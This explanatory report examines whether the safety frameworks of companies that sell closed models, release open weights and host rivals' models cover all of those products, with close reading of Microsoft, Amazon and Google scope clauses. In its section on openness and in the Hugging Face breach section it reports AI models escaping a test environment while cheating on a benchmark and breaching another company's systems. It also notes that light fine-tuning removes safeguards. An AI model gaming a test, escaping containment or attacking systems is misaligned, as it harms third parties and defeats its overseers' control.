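# How companies that back both open and closed AI models treat their safety commitments

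## What does it mean to hedge between open and closed AI models?

Hedging between open and closed AI models means keeping a business in both, so that a company benefits whichever kind customers come to prefer. Most of the large AI companies now do this. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft each train some closed models, which customers can use only through a service, and some open ones, which anyone can download. The cloud companies among them also offer rivals' models. Nearly all of the large developers have also voluntarily promised to test their most capable models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and to hold a model back if they cannot reduce the risk enough.

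### Weights, and what a developer gives up by releasing them

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is the long computation that sets them. The weights determine the model's output for any given input, so anyone with the file and hardware big enough to load it can run the model. That hardware can be modest. Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, runs on two Apple desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

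The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines or those of a cloud company it has a contract with. Customers send requests over the internet and get answers back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them. The licence may still restrict how the model is used. Meta released Muse Spark Open under its own licence, which has some commercial limits, though many developers can use the model free of charge.

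The difference matters for safety because most of a developer's ways to limit misuse depend on keeping control of the weights. The developer of a closed model can monitor requests, add filters, ban accounts, fix faults quickly or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for the published copies. In July 2026, Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported an argument by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that capable open-weight models become harder to control because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release.

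Safeguards inside the model do not reliably survive either. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has the weights can train it again. This is called fine-tuning, and it takes far less data and computing power than the original training. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on making open-weight models resist such tampering. One approach, "unlearning", tries to remove harmful knowledge after training, but studies found that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could reverse it. Leaving harmful topics out of the training data looked more robust, but the review described the protective techniques for open-weight models as immature. Modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

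There is also a safety case for openness. Nvidia, the chip maker, argues that defenders need to inspect and run advanced models on their own machines, and an incident in July 2026 supports this. According to Axios, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment while trying to cheat on a benchmark and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a large public library of models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so the company used open models that it could run itself. A developer can consider such benefits before it publishes a model's weights, but it cannot take the weights back if it judges wrongly. This makes testing before release especially important for open-weight models.

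### Three roles that one company can combine

A company can sell access to closed models, release open weights of its own, and host third-party models (those trained by someone else, as opposed to its own first-party models), all at the same time. A model can also move from one of these roles to another. Meta introduced its most capable model, Muse Wonder, on 12 October 2026, and *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company plans to keep it proprietary. Three days later, Meta published Muse Spark Open, whose weights are those of an existing Meta model, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) shows.

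Hosting can mean either of two arrangements, which give the host very different powers. In a managed service, the host runs the model on its own machines and customers send it requests. Every request passes through the host's systems, so the host could log, filter or refuse it. In a listing, the host puts the model's weights in a catalogue, and customers download them or set up the model themselves, often on computers they rent from the same host. The host can remove the listing or close a customer's account, but it does not normally see what customers ask the model, and removing the listing does not affect copies customers already have.

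Meta's announcement separately lists seven platforms, including Groq and Together AI, that run Muse Spark Open as a service, and four catalogues that offer its weights for download: Hugging Face, Amazon SageMaker AI, Google Cloud Model Garden and Microsoft Foundry Models. The same weights are therefore a first-party model for Meta and a third-party model for Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of its largest competitors. Meta tested the model under its own safety framework, but what the other three companies must do under theirs is a separate question.

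Amazon combines the roles more fully than most. On 1 December 2026 it published Ergo, an open-weight model for software engineering and multi-step tasks carried out by AI agents. Customers can use Ergo on Bedrock, Amazon's managed service, or download it and run it on their own hardware (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Amazon still has closed models of its own, although The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* reported in July that it was keeping only a few, including Nova 2 Lite. It also hosts other companies' open and closed models. It offers Chinese models through its cloud (Herrera, 2026, *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*), and in the same week as Ergo it announced that Bedrock would carry OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, according to the Japanese trade site クラウド Watch (2026, *AWSがAIエージェント基盤を6層で強化へ、OpenAI「GPT-6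 Cyber」のBedrock提供も発表*).

The table gives one example for each role. A year in brackets marks an example from 2025, which the company may have since replaced. A dash means the company has no well-known product in that role.

| Company | Own closed model | Own open-weight model | Third-party model it hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | MAI-1-preview (2025) | Phi-4-reasoning (2025) | Muse Spark Open, as a listing |
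| Google | Gemini 4 | Gemma 3 (2025) | Muse Spark Open, as a listing |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | Ergo | GPT-6 Cyber, as a managed service |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | gpt-oss-120b (2025) | — |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | Muse Spark Open | — |
| Nvidia | — | Nemotron 3 Ultra | DeepSeek-R1 (2025), as a managed service |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Grok 4 series | Grok 2.5 (2025) | — |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max (2025) | Qwen3-235B (2025) | DeepSeek-R1 (2025), as a managed service |
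| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 (2025) | Mistral Large 4 | — |
| Anthropic (for comparison) | Claude Fable 5.2 | — | — |

Some entries in the table are less settled than they look. Meta may yet become a host. In July, PYMNTS's *Meta Plans Cloud Business to Take on Big Tech Rivals* (2026) reported that Meta planned to sell computing power and access to models, but the plans were still in development and could change, according to The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026). Mistral had promised Mistral Large 4 as an open model but had not published the weights by mid-October, according to Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026). By December, Amazon (2026) was listing it among the open-weight models it compared with Ergo. The balance between the roles also varies widely. Axios described Google and OpenAI as offering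 mostly closed models, yet both signed an industry letter in July 2026 supporting open weights. Anthropic did not sign, and because it sells only closed models, it is the natural comparison for companies that hedge.

### What the companies have promised

The main safety promise is a frontier safety framework, a document in which a company explains how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compares the twelve frameworks that existed at the end of 2025 and lists nine recurring parts.

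Most of the parts are steps in a procedure. The company first works out how a model might contribute to a catastrophe, such as by guiding someone with little training through making a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that danger would become serious. Microsoft, for example, grades each dangerous ability as low, medium, high or critical. A model reaches "high" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if, among other things, it gives a moderately skilled person, such as someone with a science education, meaningful help in developing and delivering a known weapon. The framework then sets out when the company runs evaluations and how hard its testers must try to draw out everything the model can do, since a weak test makes a model look safer than it is.

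If a model crosses a threshold, the company must add safeguards. Some protect the weights from theft, and others, such as filters and access limits, keep users from reaching the dangerous ability. If the safeguards fall short, the company must delay the release or, in the stricter frameworks, stop developing the model. The rest of the framework covers who oversees this process and how the company revises the document.

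The frameworks differ most on the commitments that would restrict companies most. All twelve companies promised safeguards on deployment, but only nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI were among those that gave conditions for halting a release but not development, while Nvidia gave conditions for halting development but not a release. Companies also measure danger differently. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, a test of marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what people can already do with other available tools.

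METR's counts describe the documents as they stood a year ago, and companies have rewritten several since. Anthropic's policy went from version 2.2 to version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*, and Meta now tests its models under a new document, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks, but judged that these have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who decides.

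Two standard parts of safety commitments work poorly for open-weight models. A company cannot protect weights from theft if it gives them away, and filters on its own servers do not affect copies that run elsewhere. The remaining safeguards are testing before release and the decision whether to release the model at all.

### Which models the Seoul commitments cover

Most companies wrote their frameworks because they had agreed to. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which committed them to publishing a framework before the next summit, in France. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia and three others joined in February 2025. Of the ten companies in the table, only Alibaba is on neither list. Not every signatory has published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*,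 last updated around the end of 2025, included Mistral among those that had not.

Signatories commit to "assess the risks posed by their frontier models or systems" throughout development and use, including before deployment. They also commit to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they will stay below them. If no safeguard can keep the risk under the threshold, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

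The scope of the commitments depends on how "their" is read. The commitments neither explicitly include nor exclude models trained by others, hosting, or the listing of weights. A narrow reading limits the duty to models a signatory trained. A wider reading is possible because the text also refers to "systems" and to deploying them, and a cloud company that runs an outside model behind its own filters and sells access to it could fairly be said to deploy a system of its own. It is much harder to argue that the commitments cover a company that only lists a model's weights. The commitments also don't address companies that further train another developer's open model. Some later frameworks and laws try to settle that case with the idea of substantial fine-tuning, meaning further training large enough to bring the altered model under the rules.

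The word "frontier" also narrows the duty for first-party models. The commitments apply only to highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones (by less than a year, Bengio and colleagues estimate), so a signatory could argue that the promise covers its closed flagship but not its open release. Whether Ergo matches the most advanced models, for example, depends on the benchmark, and the commitments leave that choice to the signatory. In the results that Amazon published, Ergo scored 74.2 on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, slightly above GPT-6 Astra's 71.2, but only 21.3 to Astra's 67.9 on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of scientific computing tasks.

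Even the security promise covers only "proprietary and unreleased model weights". That limit is reasonable, since there is nothing left to guard once weights are public, but it means the signatories did not say what they owe the public for weights they have released.

Companies have tended to report on the models they trained. Amazon called itself "both a developer and deployer of AI" in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), but the report mainly covers its own Nova models, which were only one of the model families that customers could buy on Bedrock.

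For any company that hedges between open and closed models, one question is whether its safety commitments cover everything it distributes, including the models it lists or runs for others and the weights it gives away. Another is whether backing both kinds of model makes those commitments easier or harder to keep.

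## Why do companies back both, and what does that do to their incentives?

Most companies that back both open and closed models earn much of their money from something other than selling access to a model. A cloud company rents out computers to run whatever models its customers choose, and a chip maker earns from any model that needs its chips. A lab that sells a closed model depends on controlling who can offer it, and a good free substitute pushes its prices down. These interests explain much of what the companies said about open weights in 2026, and they affect what it costs a company to keep a safety promise.

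### What each kind of business earns from openness

Amazon is the clearest case of the cloud motive. By July 2026, OpenAI had committed to buy $138 billion of computing from Amazon's cloud business, and Anthropic more than $100 billion, according to The Next Web. Amazon's own Nova models never became well known and were expensive to run for the value they returned. Amazon wound down some of them, including the high-end Premier and Omni models and the image and video generators, but kept supporting them for existing customers. It moved staff and computing power to a single new research group, which later produced Ergo. A spokesperson denied that Amazon was retreating from AI models, but with fewer of its own, it relied more on other developers for the models it sold.

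Ergo has not ended that reliance. On software tasks that Amazon drew from its own businesses and kept out of training, Ergo scored 65.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. An analyst told Herrera that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn’t leapfrog anyone". The day after the launch, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced that customers could run Claude inside their own data centres through an Amazon service.

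A free model can also help a company sell its other products. Amazon is testing a faster version of Ergo that runs on its own Trainium chips, and Millward quotes an Amazon executive promising to tune partners' models for the same chips. Ergo's licence also protects Amazon's hosting business from rival clouds. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) points out that the licence is Amazon's own rather than a standard open-source one. Anyone may modify Ergo and build it into a product free of charge, but a company that sells hosted access to it needs a separate agreement once its group's revenue passes $20 million in twelve months, according to KBY Technologies' *Amazon Ergo Open-Weight Model*.

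Nvidia has a simpler reason to back open models. Shepard (2026) observed in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that they could spread AI use around the world and so raise chip sales. According to Axios, the same spread could make AI more of a commodity and squeeze margins at OpenAI and Anthropic as both prepare to go public.

The stock market provided a rough test of this in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best closed ones. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared share prices from 15 to 17 July. Two Chinese companies that mainly develop models lost the most: Zhipu AI fell 35.1% and MiniMax 17.1%. Companies with large businesses around their models fell much less. Amazon lost 3.0%, Tencent 1.3%, Alibaba 0.7% and Microsoft 0.5%.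 Taboga argues that open weights move profits towards whoever owns the things customers need besides a model, such as data centres, existing contracts and other software. Other news, including company results and the war with Iran, was moving prices on those days, so Taboga does not treat the falls as effects of the release. But the argument fits what later happened to Moonshot, which had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the serving capacity, which cloud companies sell, to meet all the demand.

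### What economic models predict

Economists studied mixed strategies in ordinary software well before large language models. *Mixed Source* (Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes, 2009) models a company whose program consists of a base and extensions that are worthless without it. The company can open either part, both or neither. If it opens a part, users can improve it, which makes the product more valuable. Opening the base also creates a free version of the product, which takes some of the company's customers. The company also sells something that the free version lacks, such as technical support.

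For a company with no competitors, the best choice in this model depends on how valuable that extra good is and how much users' improvements add. When both are low, the company opens only the extensions. At intermediate values it opens only the base, and when both are high it opens everything, because a valuable extra good keeps most customers paying even though a free version exists. When two companies compete with products of similar quality, one tends to stay closed while the other opens part of its product. The company with the weaker product is generally more willing to open.

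This describes Amazon fairly well, since it has a weaker model and a very valuable extra business. Other predictions fit AI less well. In the theoretical model, a company often becomes more closed when a free rival appears from outside. But after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable open model, in January 2025, some American labs responded by publishing open-weight models of their own, as Taboga notes. The technology also differs, because someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights improves their own copy, and the original developer may never see the result.

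*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) studied language models directly, using data on major releases. A lead of 10 points (out of 100) over the best existing open model was associated with a drop of 10 to 11 percentage points in the likelihood that the developer would open its own. Large technology companies were about 20% more likely to open a model than other profit-seeking developers. Habibi argues that a company that opens a model gives up immediate sales in return for faster progress on a technology it uses throughout its products. This trade is most attractive to a company with a significant but not dominant share of those uses, because small companies need the revenue now and a dominant one gains little from outside help. Habibi's analysis also implies that a company with a large lead may profit from slowing its open rivals, for example by lobbying for limits on open models.

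A company's best choice can also change over time. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a developer that sets a fee and a degree of openness before a competitor arrives. Openness attracts customers by making the model cheaper to adapt, but it also makes it easier for them to switch to the competitor later. Their experience with the first model gives them a reason to stay. If this experience matters little, the developer opens fully, charges a high fee and accepts that customers will leave. If it matters more, the developer restricts openness to keep them. If it matters a great deal, the developer can cut its fee and open up again, though not completely. Meta has similarly moved back and forth. It made its Llama models widely available through 2025, launched Muse Spark without downloadable weights in April 2026, and published Muse Spark weights in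 October.

None of these models includes safety as a factor in the company's decision, which suggests that a company could open or close an AI model for reasons unrelated to how dangerous it is. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) does include safety. It models one developer that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses then decide on extra safety training of their own before competing for customers. Accidents cost the businesses money but do not directly hurt the developer.

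Tsoy finds that the competing businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer may spend too little, because it recovers only part of the value of its safety work through the fees it negotiates. Tsoy considers everyday failures such as toxic output or bad legal advice, but not catastrophic risks. The reasoning also suggests a problem that Tsoy does not model. A developer that releases open weights collects no fee from people who download and run the model themselves, so it loses even that partial reward for making the model safer. Its remaining incentives are its reputation, its income from hosting the model, and whatever it has promised.

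### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's refusal

These interests became public in a dispute over US policy. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered action against open models after Kimi K3 appeared, including sanctions on Chinese labs that it accused of improper distillation. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On 24 July a group of companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

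The signatories ask policymakers to give startups more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also want any action on distillation to target unlawful copying rather than the technique itself. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including modified versions that are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outside researchers can find faults in open models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They do not propose mandatory testing before release.

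Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed the open-weights letter on the first day, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. Google, OpenAI and SpaceX joined over the weekend. Amazon had signed by 28 July, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026), and by 3 August the list had passed 270 names. Of the ten companies in the earlier table, all but Alibaba and Anthropic signed, counting SpaceX's signature as SpaceXAI's.

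OpenAI's signature was the most surprising, because two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had grouped it with Anthropic as a sceptic. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), OpenAI and Google left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that all three depend on when they signed.

Anthropic answered on 27 July in a post by Amodei. He wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop misuse, because the likely misusers are not legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

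Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence such as a vaccine would take years to produce and distribute. He wanted testing before release to settle such questions.

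Anthropic's critics saw a commercial motive. Venture capitalist Bill Gurley said that open weights compete with the company's "corporate economic strategy", according to The Next Web. The publication also noted that the White House had accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from an Anthropic model, so Anthropic had a direct commercial grievance. Two of Amodei's three requests would hold back competitors, but the third, mandatory testing, would also apply to Anthropic. The signatories stand to gain from their position too, so commercial motives don't show which side is right. Nvidia sells more chips if open models spread, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out more computers.

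Employees of the signatory companies also held more varied views than the letter suggests. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government on 28 July to support tools for deliberately slowing the frontier of automated AI development. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and, according to Axios, staff of Google DeepMind and Meta.

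### How both sides used the Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face earlier that month gave each side an example. Nvidia used it to launch the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, with 37 members. The alliance promotes open research and asks regulators to support open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios, though Nvidia also said the world needs both open and closed models. Its case rests on the investigation after the breach, for which Hugging Face had to use an open model. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, from a Chinese developer, to go through more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, The Next Web reported.

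Sceptics of open weights can point to the attack, in which OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown software flaw. Axios linked the attack to Amodei's warning about losing control of released weights. OpenAI could at least shut down or correct its own models.

Both lessons are weaker than they look. The attacking models were closed and under their developer's control, which did not prevent the breach. The open model was useful because the closed ones refused a legitimate job. A developer can fix that without publishing weights, for example by giving vetted defenders special access, as Anthropic already does with its cybersecurity models through Project Glasswing. The episode does show how easily a user can switch models after a refusal. Hugging Face had a good reason to switch, but an attacker could do the same.

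### How hedging could weaken commitments

The most direct danger is that a company keeps its safety promises for some products while earning more and more from others. If a safety framework covers only models the company trained, each customer who switches from a first-party to a third-party model loses the framework's protection, even though the company has broken no promise. Amazon's retreat from Nova made this gap more important because it gave other developers' models a larger place in what Amazon offers. The company has little incentive to close the gap, since a host that adds checks bears their cost while a rival can offer the same model without them.

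A cloud company also loses money by restricting a supplier's models if it has invested in that supplier and expects large payments from it. According to State of AI, Amazon is both Anthropic's largest investor and its host. Amazon still reported a weakness in Anthropic's Fable 5, so a financial tie does not always stop a host from reporting problems.

Demand may also move towards less protected models. When a company adds strict filters to its closed model, some customers will find that it refuses legitimate work and will choose an open model from the same catalogue. The company keeps the customer and can truthfully report that its closed model is well protected. Over time it may find that its safeguards do little harm to its business because fewer people use the product that has them. It may also decide, on grounds of marginal risk, that strict safeguards on the closed model are pointless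 if open ones offer the same help.

Backing both can also affect safety commitments through lobbying. A binding rule would hold a company to voluntary commitments that it could otherwise drop when its interests change. But a company that backs both open and closed models has more to lose from rules on either kind, so it has more reason to oppose them. The July letter is only limited evidence of this, because its signatories opposed early restrictions on open weights but not necessarily all testing. Anthropic itself mentioned recent industry proposals to test the most capable models, whether open or closed, and a company could support such tests and still sign the letter.

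### How hedging could strengthen them

A company that sells many products under one name has more to lose from a scandal in any of them. A bank that rents computers from Microsoft, uses its office software and runs models from its catalogue may reconsider the whole relationship if one of those models causes serious harm. Taboga lists customers' trust among the assets that protect large companies when models become cheap. The risk of losing that trust should give a host a reason to check even a model that earns it little. This incentive is weaker if customers blame the developer of a third-party model instead of the host, or if someone misuses downloaded weights on a private computer and the public never learns where the copy came from.

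Testing skill is easier to share. Finding out whether a model can help to build a weapon takes specialists, secure facilities and practice in drawing out hidden abilities. A company that has these for its closed flagship can also use them on its open releases and the models it hosts, at fairly low extra cost. A company that hosts many developers' models can also compare them. A small company that only publishes weights may have no such team. Testing records, rather than the economic argument, would show whether large companies actually use their teams this way.

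Hedging can also make it cheaper to delay a model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has a new closed model that would earn 100 a month, but tests find a dangerous ability that will take a month to fix. If the closed model is the company's only product, the delay costs 100. If the company also hosts substitutes, and customers waiting for the new model spend 60 on those, the delay costs 40. The lower cost makes it easier to keep a promise to hold back a dangerous model, especially when managers are unsure how serious the danger is.

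For a company that sells only closed models, the real cost could exceed 100. The leading developer's frontier releases typically come one week after a rival's, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), so a month's lag is long. Customers who spend that month learning a competitor's model may not come back, for the reason Xu and colleagues describe. A host can keep those customers on its own cloud, but it saves less than the example suggests if it must pass part of the 60 on to the developers of the substitutes.

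The lower cost does not mean that the delay makes anyone safer. Suppose that harm is proportional to use, and that each unit of spending on the new model carries one unit of risk. Without a delay, the month's risk is 100. With a delay, the 60 spent on substitutes produces a risk of 60 if they are just as risky per unit, but 120 if they have weaker safeguards and are twice as risky. The delay reduces total risk only if the substitutes are less than about 1.67 times as risky per unit as the model the company held back.

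Real misuse isn't spread evenly across customers, and that could push the result either way. People who want dangerous help have the strongest reason to look for a model with weak safeguards, so they may account for much of the switching between models. But a substitute that lacks the dangerous ability can't provide that help, however weak its safeguards are. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models decisions to release open weights, likewise treats the benefit of giving defenders a model first as depending partly on an adversary's access to substitutes. A company that wants its delay to reduce risk therefore has to test the models it is still selling for the same ability, including those it did not train.

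## Do safety frameworks cover models a company hosts but did not train?

Safety frameworks mostly do not cover models that a company hosts but did not train. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all offer customers models that other companies trained, and none of the three clearly promises in its frontier safety framework to test such a model for severe risks before offering it. Microsoft has a rule for outside models that it retrains, but the rule applies only to retraining on a very large scale. Each framework specifies which models it covers, and a few words in that passage can include or exclude a whole catalogue of models.

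### Microsoft's 2025 version

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) sets out two stages of testing. Microsoft first screens a model on benchmarks of six general abilities, including scientific reasoning, planning and advanced software engineering. If the model shows "frontier capabilities", testers then assess it more deeply for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and grade each one from low to critical. The grades determine whether Microsoft may release the model. If a model is never screened, the deeper assessment and the release rules that depend on it do not apply either.

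A model qualified for screening if a Microsoft team was optimising it for frontier capabilities, if Microsoft "otherwise expects" that it may have them, or if its pre-training, the long first stage of training, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Microsoft defined frontier capabilities as a significant jump beyond the best existing performance in one of the six abilities, or better-than-frontier performance in most of them.

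The screening rules could have covered hosted models. Only the rule about optimising mentions Microsoft's own teams, while the compute rule applied to "any model". If an outside developer had trained a model with 2×10²⁶ operations in 2025 and Microsoft had offered it to customers, Microsoft would have had to screen it, on a literal reading of the compute rule. Microsoft also said the screening was meant to pick out the models that need closer study from the wide range it develops, uses and deploys, which suggests that the rules were not limited to its own models.

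Microsoft's commitments suggest that its framework was written for models it trains itself. Microsoft promised to screen a model during pre-training, again when pre-training ended, and again before deployment. A host cannot do the first two screenings on a model that another company has already finished. The security rules are written as if Microsoft runs the machines on which "its models" are trained. Microsoft promised to pause development as well as deployment if it found a risk that it could not reduce. It also introduced the screening as a check on "Microsoft's most advanced models".

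The most likely explanation is that Microsoft was thinking of its own models and did not consider whether to exclude others. The loose wording still had some value, because a customer or employee could have cited "any model" and asked why Microsoft had not screened one it hosted.

### What Microsoft changed in 2026

A year later, Microsoft replaced all of these triggers, including the 10²⁶ trigger and the catch-all for models it expects to have frontier capabilities. Under the February 2026 version of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, Microsoft screens every model that is "in scope" of frontier-AI laws, such as those of the EU, California and New York, as well as first- and third-party models that it has substantially fine-tuned. Microsoft also removed its definition of frontier capabilities, although a model must still show them before it gets the deeper assessment.

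The change log for Microsoft's framework does not mention hosted models. In two short entries on the new scope, Microsoft says it aligned the framework's scope with that of regulations and added a definition of substantially fine-tuned models. The other entries cover two new risk areas (loss of control and harmful manipulation), the timing of reviews and repeat tests, and minor edits. Microsoft used to promise a new deeper assessment at least every six months. It now promises one when a deployed model's risk profile changes materially, though it still repeats the screening every six months.

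The legal trigger is also ambiguous. A leading OpenAI model is "in scope" of California's law even when Microsoft hosts it, although the legal duties fall mainly on OpenAI. Read literally, the clause would require Microsoft to screen many of the most capable models in its catalogue. An appendix shows that Microsoft did not intend this. In the entries on loss of control and harmful manipulation, Microsoft writes that the framework "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft". This description is the clearest indication of the framework's purpose, but it is missing from the scope clause, where a reader would look for it. It is also not quite accurate, since the fine-tuning rule covers third-party models too.

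For Microsoft's own models, the new version may be stricter. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Microsoft's old threshold, so some smaller models now qualify. But the scope of Microsoft's voluntary commitment now depends on legislation, so if legislators narrow the laws, the framework narrows too, without any decision by the company.

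OpenAI instead responded to the same laws by writing a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal duties. It also kept its older voluntary policy, which does not depend on legal compute thresholds. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document, it called the older policy the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

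### How much fine-tuning brings an outside model in

Microsoft's 2026 fine-tuning rule commits it to screening some models that other companies trained and it later modified. Microsoft must screen its modified version if the fine-tuning used more than one third of the computation that went into the base model. For a base model that took 6×10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 2×10²⁴. When the computation used to train a third-party frontier model is unknown, Microsoft assumes 10²⁵ operations, which puts the threshold at about 3.3×10²⁴.

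The assumption makes the rule looser for bases trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations and stricter for larger ones. Suppose Microsoft spends 2.5×10²⁴ operations on fine-tuning the base in the example. It has to screen the result if it knows the base's true size, but not if it doesn't, because the work then falls below the default trigger. For a base of 10²⁶ operations, the trigger based on its true size would be about 3.3×10²⁵, ten times the default.

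Either way, the trigger is very high. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6×10²⁴ operations, the same as the base in the example. To pass the trigger, Microsoft would have to train it further on more than 3.3 trillion tokens, which is closer in scale to building a second model than to adapting one for a product.

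Training that removes safeguards can use far less compute than the trigger. Bengio and colleagues reported that fewer than 100 examples can be enough to undo unlearning. Training this model once on 100 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 6×10¹⁶ operations, some 33 million times less than the trigger. A compute rule makes sense for finding models that may have gained new abilities, since those often need a lot of training, but Microsoft cannot use it to determine whether a modified model has lost its protections.

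The rule also applies only when Microsoft does the fine-tuning, so a customer who retrains an outside model on rented Microsoft machines would not trigger it. Microsoft does not say whether several smaller rounds of fine-tuning count together.

Hosting an unmodified model involves no fine-tuning, so Microsoft's framework does not require screening. Suppose an outside model can already give serious help with a biological weapon. Microsoft must screen it if the company retrains it heavily, for any purpose, but not if it offers the original to customers unchanged. This is odd because the danger the framework is meant to find is the same in both cases.

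### How Amazon and Google define their scope

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* is more explicit about its scope. In it, the company promises not to deploy "frontier AI models developed by Amazon" that exceed its risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards. Its rules on testing and approval are also limited to models Amazon developed. Because Amazon presents the framework as consistent with the Seoul commitments, it has in effect chosen the narrow reading of those commitments and left out the systems it builds around other companies' models.

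Amazon is adding OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber to Bedrock. One threshold in Amazon's safety framework covers models that would let a moderately skilled attacker discover valuable new software flaws and automate their exploitation. If Amazon had trained GPT-6 Cyber as a frontier model, the company would have to test it against that threshold and hold it back if safeguards were inadequate. Because OpenAI trained it, the framework requires neither step, even though customers will reach the model through Amazon's own service.

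Amazon also does not explain whether it would count a modified version of another developer's model as one it had developed. A company could take open weights, train them much further and sell the result under its own name.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar but less obvious limit. Its scope section refers to "frontier AI models", which the glossary defines as models whose general abilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". The word "other" makes sense only if the model being defined is also Google's. When Google decides whether a model's safeguards are adequate, however, it may consider whether a similar model from another company is already available with weaker ones. Google could therefore take account of a model it hosts when it sets safeguards for Gemini, without having to assess the hosted model.

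Under the same definition, an open Google model that came close to Gemini would be a frontier model and would need the full assessment. A much weaker model might not need it, though Google can still choose to check non-frontier models for large gains in ability.

### Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI

Nvidia's position is less clear. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope et al., 2025) reported that the company had no frontier models under development. It defined a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced existing models, whereas the Seoul commitments also cover models that match them. Under Nvidia's definition, the company could publish the weights of a model that equals the best in the world without having released a frontier model.

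Nvidia's general risk process covers much more. The company gives each product a score from 1 to 5 based on its intended use, its abilities and how independently it acts. A model with a wide variety of undefined abilities gets a 5, and an independent committee must then approve a detailed risk assessment. The products include downloadable model files and an online service where customers try out models. These categories don't depend on who trained the model, so on a literal reading DeepSeek-R1, which Nvidia has hosted, could also score 5. But the scoring begins in a product's design phase and the later checks follow its development, which suggests that Simkin and colleagues had Nvidia's own products in mind.

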